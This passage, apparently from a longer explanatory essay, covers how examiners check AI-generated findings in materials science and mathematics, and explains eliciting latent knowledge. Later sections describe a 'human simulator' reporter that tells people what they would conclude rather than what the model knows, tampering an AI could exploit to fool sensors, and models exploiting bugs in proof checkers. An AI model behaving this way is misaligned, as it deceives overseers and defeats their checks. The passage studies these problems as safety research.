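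This is awkward for DFT, because each place in the calculation has to hold one whole atom. Researchers usually substitute a small ordered version, in which the two elements might take turns. At absolute zero, an ordered version may well have the lowest energy, but a furnace is hot, and heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of places equally, random mixing lowers the free energy, which determines what is stable at a given temperature, by about

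kT ln 2

per place, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this comes to 76 meV. Elements of similar size and charge gain little energy from taking turns, so they usually stay mixed.

Software may classify an ordered version of a known disordered crystal as a new crystal, because the ordered version has a longer repeating unit and often less symmetry. For example, if each place in a row holds tantalum or chromium at random, every place is the same on average, so the pattern repeats after one place. If the row instead runs tantalum, chromium, chromium, the pattern repeats after three. Other proportions and orders give more versions, so a model can produce an almost endless number of apparently new crystals from one that chemists have known for decades.

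### The dispute over GNoME

GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals. About 381,000 of them remained stable when they were also compared with one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once novel, credible and useful.

Their main reason for doubting the predictions was disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal. GNoME lists TbSmSeO₂, for example, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix, giving the crystal a structure that chemists already know from a lanthanum compound. The symmetry of the listed crystals suggests that this problem is common. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list account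 for about 34% of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects crystals that chemists have reported, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of entries. Listing elements in separate positions when they would really mix would produce this kind of difference.

The objection about usefulness is easier to check. The list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities, and 23,529 compounds of technetium, neptunium and plutonium, which are highly radioactive. Together these make up about 11% of the entries.

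Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced all ten to structures in the ICSD. This result lets us be 95% confident that at least 74% of the list can be traced to ICSD structures. But several of the ten entries combined a known structure with elements that nobody had reported in it. Cheetham and Seshadri count a new composition in a known structure as a discovery, so their sample is better evidence that the structures were already known than that the compounds were.

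DeepMind stands by "all claims" in the GNoME paper, according to a spokesperson's statement reported by Silicon Republic. The paper contains a better defence. GNoME's candidates came from databases saved in 2021, and other researchers kept making crystals after that. The ICSD contains 736 independently made crystals that match GNoME's predictions. The comparison is close to a prospective test, and no DFT error could have produced the matches.

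The 736 crystals are only 0.2% of the 381,000, but chemists have never tried to make most of the rest, so this is not a success rate. Judging GNoME by these matches would require knowing how many of the crystals chemists made in those years GNoME did not predict, and how many of the 736 were close variants of older ones. Merchant and colleagues give a similar figure for the Materials Project, a public database of calculated and known crystals. GNoME's predictions included 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions added after the saved version, and 91% of these matched in structure. This is weaker evidence than the 736 matches, because the additions may include crystals that exist only as calculations.

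The review *From prediction to realization* (2026) still gives "several hundred" as the number of AI-predicted crystals that laboratories have made. That figure dates from when the predictions came out, so it does not include any crystals made since.

### Seventeen days in a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab tried to close the gap between prediction and experiment by automating the chemistry. It worked in five steps:

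1. Researchers took crystals from the Materials Project that were on the hull or within 10 meV of it and were missing from the ICSD. They removed those that would react with air and kept the ones with readily available ingredients.
2. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours and ground up the product.
4. A machine scanned the product with X-rays for eight minutes, and software worked out which crystals it contained.
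5. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm suggested a new recipe.

The fourth step caused the most trouble. X-rays scatter off a crystal's regular layers and come out strongly only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and the heights depend partly on how many electrons the atoms have. In a method called Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the structure to make this sum small:

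Σ w · (measured − calculated)²

The sum runs over all the angles, and w gives more weight to more precise measurements. A good fit means the proposed structure could have produced the pattern, but another structure might fit just as well.

The A-Lab chose which structures to fit by running 100 variants of one neural network and taking the most common answer. It treated the share of variants that agreed as its confidence. But the variants were trained on the same data, so they could easily agree on a mistake.

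The A-Lab team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets (71%) in 17 days, according to Chemistry World. The team made two more with human help, for a total of 43. It classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of those 36.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very poorly | 18 | KBaPrWO₆ |
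| The fitted structure isn't the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

Some compounds had more than one problem. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that two thirds of its successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known. Five of the products are relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used and that people have rediscovered several times since.

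X-rays can sometimes rule out the predicted order. In Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, ordered nickel and antimony would give a strong peak at 17.9°, but the A-Lab's data have no such peak. In Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, X-rays barely distinguish chromium, which has 24 electrons, from iron, which has 26, so the ordered crystal would give almost the same pattern as the disordered one that chemists described in 1970. The A-Lab's X-ray pattern was therefore not a severe test of the claim that the crystal was new and ordered.

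Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But a later automated comparison also suggests that the compounds weren't new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports that a program found close geometric matches in the ICSD for all 43 compounds within a few seconds. Only two had the same composition as their match, so most of the matches are leads for a chemist to follow up, not proof that the compounds were already known.

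Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the results because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, then re-examined the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the targets from other known crystals. (Leeman and colleagues had also examined 36, by coincidence.) The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and removed the word "novel" from the original paper's title.

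The two assessments differ less than their totals suggest. The A-Lab's team counts a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. Both can be right about Mg₃NiO₄, because the powder had the intended proportions of magnesium and nickel, but the two were mixed at random, as in a series of compounds chemists have studied for years. The two groups still disagree about the fits that Leeman and colleagues called meaningless. The re-examination is fairly good evidence here, because the team tried known crystals as alternatives and outside reviewers assessed the results. Neutron diffraction could help with the closest cases, because it can often distinguish elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

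Szymanski and colleagues conclude from their success rate that calculations can identify crystals that a laboratory can make. This may well be true, but the experiment had no comparison group. All the A-Lab's targets were on the hull or very near it, whereas the team that found halicin also tested compounds that its network had scored badly. Among the A-Lab's targets, calculated stability showed no clear relationship to success. Many also had a composition identical or similar to that of a compound chemists had already made, which improved their chances whatever DFT predicted.

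A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with the original figure of 41 new compounds. The laboratory now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* People can't study every pattern at that speed, and Dairaghi reports that the team's newer software flags ambiguous ones for an expert.

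### MatterGen's crystal

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals instead of sifting through a list. It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step, and researchers can ask for a particular property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked for four values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. They generated 8,192 candidates for each value, filtered them down to 75, and chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing a crystal of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that they identified as TaCr₂O₆.

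MatterGen had predicted an ordered crystal, but in the powder the two metals were randomly distributed over the same sites. Zeni and colleagues reported this disorder. Because disorder can make a known crystal look new, they had also added 117,652 disordered structures from the ICSD to the set they used to check novelty, and had designed a program to match ordered crystals with disordered ones.

The check still missed a closely related compound, TaCrO₄. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, points out that chemists first reported it in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. The disordered crystals of TaCrO₄ and TaCr₂O₆ have the same structure, except that tantalum fills half of the metal sites in TaCrO₄ and a third in TaCr₂O₆. The published descriptions look different partly because one is rotated by 90° relative to the other. Juelsholt suspects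 that arbitrary choices like this kept the matching program from detecting the similarity, though the difference in proportions may also have contributed.

The 1972 structure of TaCrO₄ was also in the dataset used to check whether MatterGen's outputs were new, and the training data contained three ordered versions of the compound. This is weaker leakage than seeing the exact answer, because nobody had reported tantalum and chromium in a ratio of one to two. But chemists knew that the two metals could mix over a wide range of proportions, so MatterGen had at most predicted a new proportion in a known series.

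Juelsholt also found that the powder probably didn't have the predicted proportions. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens the X-ray peaks, especially at large angles. Zeni and colleagues' Rietveld fit set the value for this vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. A program can partly make up for the missing vibration by putting too much chromium and too little tantalum in the shared places, since chromium, with 24 electrons to tantalum's 73, also weakens the peaks.

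| | Fit with no vibration | Juelsholt's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Metal places filled by tantalum | 33% | 43% |
| Leftover chromium oxide, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Mismatch with the data (χ², lower is better) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The amount of chromium in the whole powder hardly helps to choose between the fits. With the leftover oxide included, the first fit implies about 2.1 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and the second about 1.8, both close to the intended two. Juelsholt's fit is better, but it needed a correction for an X-ray instrument whose details Zeni and colleagues had not described. Juelsholt therefore acknowledges that 43% may be wrong too, and suggests measuring the sample again. An electron microscope that can analyse single grains would be a good independent check, because it could measure the crystal separately from the leftover oxide.

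The hardness test was less independent than it looks. Zeni and colleagues had aimed for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa and reported coming within 20% of it. They measured a different property, stiffness under a small probe (E), and converted it with the formula

K = E / (3(1 − 2ν))

where K is the bulk modulus and ν describes how much a material bulges sideways under pressure. They took ν = 0.30 from DFT. Their best estimate of K was 169 GPa, the highest of four measurements, which they preferred because the powder probably contained gaps. The average was 158 GPa, or 21% below the target. If ν were really 0.25, the best estimate would fall from 169 to 135 GPa. Juelsholt adds that TaCrO₄, at 181 GPa, resists compression better than the supposedly new crystal.

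Zeni and colleagues had already warned in their original paper that some of MatterGen's outputs might be alloys of the same elements in different proportions. In MatterGen's favour, it also generated more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had made but that were missing from its training data. The only other known compounds Juelsholt found among its published predictions were some disordered iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already identified as a likely problem.

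### True, new or neither

In these cases, researchers took their findings from the models' outputs, so they didn't need to test whether a concept was present in the network or whether the network used it. The disputes are about whether the findings were true and whether they were new.

| Finding | Is it true? | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME's TbSmSeO₂ | Probably not in the predicted order | Only on paper |
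| The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ | Yes, but with the metals mixed | No, it belongs to a known series |
| The A-Lab's four inconclusive targets | X-rays alone can't show | Nobody can say until someone identifies the crystals |
| MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ | A similar crystal exists, probably with more tantalum | At most a new ratio in a known series |

More DFT calculations on ordered crystals would not have exposed any of these problems. An examiner could have caught the second and fourth with fairly little effort before any synthesis, by treating similar elements as interchangeable and searching the ICSD again. Catching the third requires a different instrument. For the first, a chemist could make the compound and look for the predicted order, but so many entries have this problem that it makes more sense to calculate the effect of disorder first and test only the crystals that pass.

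### A new crystal of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen

Dairaghi describes a smaller 2024 project in which Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute and colleagues trained a model on earlier simulation results and used it to screen crystals made of oxygen and two other elements. They removed candidates with rare or toxic elements and chose six to make. One turned out to be a new compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, and the team, which included specialists in characterising materials, worked out what it was.

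The team's success rate of one in six isn't comparable with the A-Lab's 63%, because the team was looking for something new to science. The choice of elements may also have made the crystal easier to confirm. Calcium has 20 electrons and ruthenium 44, so they are easy to distinguish with X-rays. Their ions also differ greatly in size and usually in charge, which makes them much less likely to share places in the crystal than terbium and samarium. In 2025, a collaboration led from Singapore used its own models on the same class of oxides and found two more new crystals.

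## What is confirmed when a result can be checked but not understood?

The disputes over new crystals were mostly about what the powder contained, but checking a mathematical proof does not require identifying a physical sample. If every step follows from the steps before it, the theorem is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. Examiners can therefore confirm a superhuman model's theorem without trusting the model, and in 2026 they confirmed some that nobody yet understood.

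### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are three widely used ones. Someone first writes the theorem and its proof in the checker's formal language. One typical rule lets a proof go from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Suppose a proof has already established the first two of these lines:

1. If 4 is even, then 5 is odd.
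2. 4 is even.
3. 5 is odd.

The checker accepts line 3 because the lines fit the rule. If line 3 were "7 is odd", which is true, the checker would still reject it because it doesn't follow from the first two lines. The checker only compares patterns of symbols, so it needs no information about what "odd" means.

People and models write proofs in large steps, which software expands into elementary steps for a small core program to check. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. The result of the check also doesn't depend on why the model wrote the proof.

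A sound checker passes no invalid proofs, unlike the test in the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, which let some false findings through. If a model fails 9,999 times and then produces a proof that passes, that proof is as valid as if it had come first. A rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, since a true theorem can have a bad proof.

Mathematicians used proof checkers long before models could write proofs. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof relied on computer calculation, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier put a proof into the proof checker Rocq in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Models have since made this work much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote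 the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) notes that checkers also let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and be confident that the assembled proof is correct.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results need no proof checker. In July 2026, a model helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and a patient reader can check the refutation with pencil and paper.

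The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this map. That subtraction is also a polynomial map, so F has a polynomial inverse. The conjecture gives a condition that was supposed to guarantee such an inverse. The derivatives of each output with respect to each input are arranged in a square grid, and the grid's determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. F meets this condition because the rows of its grid are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1.

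A non-zero determinant guarantees that points close enough together go to different places. The conjecture is therefore that a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone as a whole.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map that refutes it. From three inputs, x, y and z, it produces three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

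F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which anyone can confirm by multiplying it out. Now take the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term with an x or a y vanishes, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the outputs are

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

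The map sends two different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because a function can't send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both of them. This one counterexample is enough to show that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, although proving it true would have required an argument about infinitely many maps.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map in Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Their paper also extends the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture was still open when Tao wrote.

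### What the digestion added

The calculation settles the question but makes the map look like what Tao calls a "massive miracle". A determinant built from a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant terms, and the coefficients of all of them must be zero, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

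Others soon explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation with as little advanced algebra as possible. The version on Tao's blog, What's new, starts with a linear expression L and a quadratic expression Q in two variables, s and t:

L = as + bt

Q = cs² + dst + et²

Multiplying them gives a cubic, C = LQ. Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors. Any one of the three can serve as L, with the other two making up Q, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. The counterexample is this multiplication in disguise. In Tao's coordinates, L = xs + (1 + xy)t, and the output (−1/4, 0, 0) represents the cubic

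s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

The point (0, 0, −1/4) corresponds to choosing t as L, and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to choosing s − t/2. The third choice, −(s + t/2), corresponds to (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which F also sends to (−1/4, 0, 0).

This also explains why nearby points never collide. Tao keeps only pairs in which L and Q have no root in common. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to L.

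L and Q have five coefficients between them, but Tao needs a map with three inputs, so he imposes two conditions. The first keeps the roots apart and rules out doubling L while halving Q. The second fixes the coefficient of s²t in the cubic at 1. The pairs that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional set. For the counterexample to work, polynomials have to convert this set into ordinary three-dimensional space and back. Tao shows by calculation that they do, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

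The conjecture was already false before Tao wrote his post. The post showed mathematicians why the map sends three different points to the same point, how to derive the coefficients, and which single surprising step to investigate. They could also look for more counterexamples by multiplying other kinds of polynomial. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives a less complete explanation, which accounts for which products of variables appear in the map but not for their coefficients.

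### A proof with a certificate and human readers

Nobody can check the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem with a few lines of arithmetic. It concerns functions of many bits, each 0 or 1, whose values stay between 0 and 1. The function must be a polynomial of degree d, which means that it multiplies at most d bits together at a time. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with d = 2:

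f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the squared change in f when that bit is flipped, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f.

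They cared about this because of quantum computers. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading one influential bit after another until the probability hardly varies. The quantum computer would then be unable to answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

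Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition of it.

When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and experts had gone through it and understood it. These checks guard against different errors. *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* recounts how Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted an earlier proof in 2019 after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a gap like that. But Lean can't detect that someone has formalised the wrong conjecture, which a specialist might notice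 at once.

### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose someone formalising the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture mistakenly required the function to be both above 1 and below 0. No function meets that condition, so any claim about all such functions is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. An examiner could catch this mistake by checking that a familiar function, such as PSI's four-bit example, satisfies the formal definition. Ramos and colleagues took a similar precaution with the Jacobian counterexample by proving that the entries in their formal grid are the ordinary derivatives.

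The checker may also have a bug. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model exploited a flaw in Lean's core. A model that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one of its thousands of attempts might find such a flaw, much as the purpose-built attacker found one in KataGo. A second checker with different code is a good defence, and the Jacobian counterexample passed both Lean and Isabelle.

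Even a sound proof of the right statement establishes only that statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 MB, which is more than 2 to the power of 500 million possibilities and far too many to test.

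But the guarantee does not extend to larger inputs or to parts of a library that the 239 tests don't reach. It also covers only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could pass. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, which is that it follows its published specification. The library proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Keles would therefore like people to name the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

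People can claim more than a theorem proves in the same way. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where most experts expected no large speedup anyway. The theorem does not affect Shor's method for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern.

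Finally, a proved theorem doesn't confirm the heuristic that led the model to it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4. Multiplying 1/4 by 64 gives 16, which confirms the answer but not the method, since the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that search for proofs. The checker verifies the final proof, while whatever guided the search stays in the network's parameters. Tao's digestion explains the map but not how Fable arrived at it. To confirm a model's mathematical intuition, an examiner would have to extract it, state it and count how often it succeeds on new problems, including the failures, which laboratories seldom announce.

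### Truth and understanding at different times

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that the point of mathematics is understanding, and that answers alone are worth much less than they seem. People who lack understanding usually can't tell which question they need answered, and they can't extend an answer to new problems. Cohn grants that a model's messy proof may be correct and contain important new ideas, but considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all".

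De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. People used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without grasping some of its main ideas, but models can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a certified answer without an intelligible proof is not yet a solution. They also acknowledge that an argument can convey a grand idea without establishing that the result is true.

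One can reply that truth and understanding are separate goods and needn't arrive together. The record shows them arriving in either order:

| Result | When people knew it was true | When people understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | After months of human checking in the 1990s; Lean confirmed it in 2026 | Specialists understood it three decades before Lean checked it |
| Jacobian counterexample | The day of the announcement | Within days, apart from one step |
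| Aaronson–Ambainis theorem | When Lean accepted the proof | Several specialists did within weeks |
| Unique Games theorem | When Lean accepted the proof | Apparently nobody had by October 7, 2026 |

The reply is right about truth, and the other side doesn't really dispute it. Certainty without understanding is also useful. A computer scientist can now rely on the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem without reading its proof, and stop looking for the speedups the theorem rules out. But they can't apply the proof's ideas to another problem until somebody explains them.

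It is harder to say whether understanding will reliably follow once a result has been checked. According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has observed that AI-generated solutions often lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations, partly because the people who prompted the model can't answer questions about the result. Cohn adds that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. The Jacobian counterexample was an easy case because it fits in three lines and attracted Tao's attention.

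The Unique Games theorem implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof was among 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof relies on a recursive code that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code. Such a proof would not make the theorem more certain, but mathematicians could probably do much more with it.

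## What can examiners do when no experiment can check the answer?

Lean certified the Unique Games theorem before anybody understood its proof. Examiners can also face the reverse problem, where they understand a model's claim but can't check it. The outcome may come too late, as when a model predicts that a treatment at 40 will prevent dementia at 80. The test may be too dangerous or expensive. If a model predicts that an altered virus can't spread between people, nobody should release the virus to find out. Someone may also be able to alter the evidence so that it looks equally convincing whether or not the claim is true, in which case waiting longer or spending more may not help.

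When no experiment can check the answer, the model may be the best available source, so the examiner has to ask it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the examiner cannot verify the report.

### A diamond on camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem through the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main network, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and another network learns to predict those ratings. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

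A video of a diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating even if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them almost entirely by the video. The search may therefore choose actions that let the thief fool the camera, because they produce the same video as actions that protect the diamond.

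The predictor has to represent the difference somehow if its forecasts are accurate. If it correctly forecasts that the fake screen will tear tomorrow and reveal an empty pedestal, something in its activations must reflect that the screen is there. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they count a model as knowing that its answer is wrong if, for example, it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen. They also restrict the problem to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave borderline cases aside.

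Extra cameras that watch one another would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend such precautions but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might fool all the cameras at once.

### Two reporters that agree throughout training

Developers can question the predictor by adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers in words. They can train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that it also answers the harder ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's knowledge in the activations and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

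| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
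| A thief installs a perfect fake screen and takes the diamond | It is there | No | Yes | No |

Training rewards the reporter for matching people's labels, and both reporters match every label that people can get right, so more examples like those in the first three rows won't distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes that a network can learn to predict, the human simulator will do better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

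A human simulator would also be useless for extracting new knowledge. If an examiner asked it whether a drug would still be safe after 40 years, it would give roughly the answer the examiner already believed, and the examiner might mistake that answer for confirmation by a superhuman model.

### When the model has no concept of a diamond

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In an easy case, the predictor might record what is at each point in space. The direct translator could then find the diamond by checking the points above the pedestal, even though nothing in the predictor represents "the diamond is in the room".

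An ontology mismatch occurs when the model's concepts don't correspond to the ones people use. People might think of the vault as containing solid objects while the predictor tracks only atoms. Or a model might forecast a society's future using regularities that don't involve what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches with no neat description, where the model's internal quantities are simply different from human concepts rather than more detailed or more general. A question about a diamond would still have a correct answer, but the rule for reading that answer from the activations might be extremely complicated, and people wouldn't know how to recognise the right rule.

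### Proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce a dishonest one. A single plausible counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, because the researchers want a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

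Some proposals would improve the labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few will probably miss it, so a reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer and training will correct it. But a reporter that simulates a more patient person, who checks all 100, will still match the labels, and that reporter will miss an attack that depends on physics nobody has discovered.

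AI assistants might help people discover that physics. The breaker then objects that turning what a highly predictive network has learned into science that people can follow may take far more computing power than training the network did. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might need much more computing power to train than one that only predicts the fold. They want a method that adds little to the computing power the original system needs, because developers might otherwise not use it.

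The builder's next idea is for people to adopt the best predictive model directly instead of waiting to discover it through ordinary science. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People who used it could predict the video but wouldn't know how to label anything else.

The remaining proposals leave the labels alone and penalize features that a human simulator seems likely to have.

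| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a huge predictor may be even more complicated |
| Computing time | The simulator has to work through that reasoning for every question | The reasoning may be cheap on the questions used in training |
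| Use of results from late in the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only a video, which any predictor supplies | It can memorize its own predictor and give nonsense answers for others |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | It may learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

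In the counterexample about late results, a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond permanently and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will go ahead. But a human simulator can already answer that the diamond is safe, because people will believe so either way. The human simulator therefore needs even less of the prediction than the direct translator does.

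These counterexamples describe possible networks, so they show that a method isn't guaranteed to work but don't show how often it would fail. Christiano and colleagues consider some of them weak. They think there may be a way to choose the training questions so that honest answers take less computing time, and they say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

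In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose strategies and acknowledged that its researchers could describe a case in which each strategy they had thought of would fail. The center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of those people.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, based on why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond. Usually the reason is that the diamond will be there. If the predictor makes the same forecast for an unusual reason, such as a screen in front of the camera, the examiner should get a warning. This is less demanding than translation, because the examiner doesn't need to know what the unusual reason is. But a harmless new way of protecting the diamond could also trigger a warning.

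### Searching for truth by its logic

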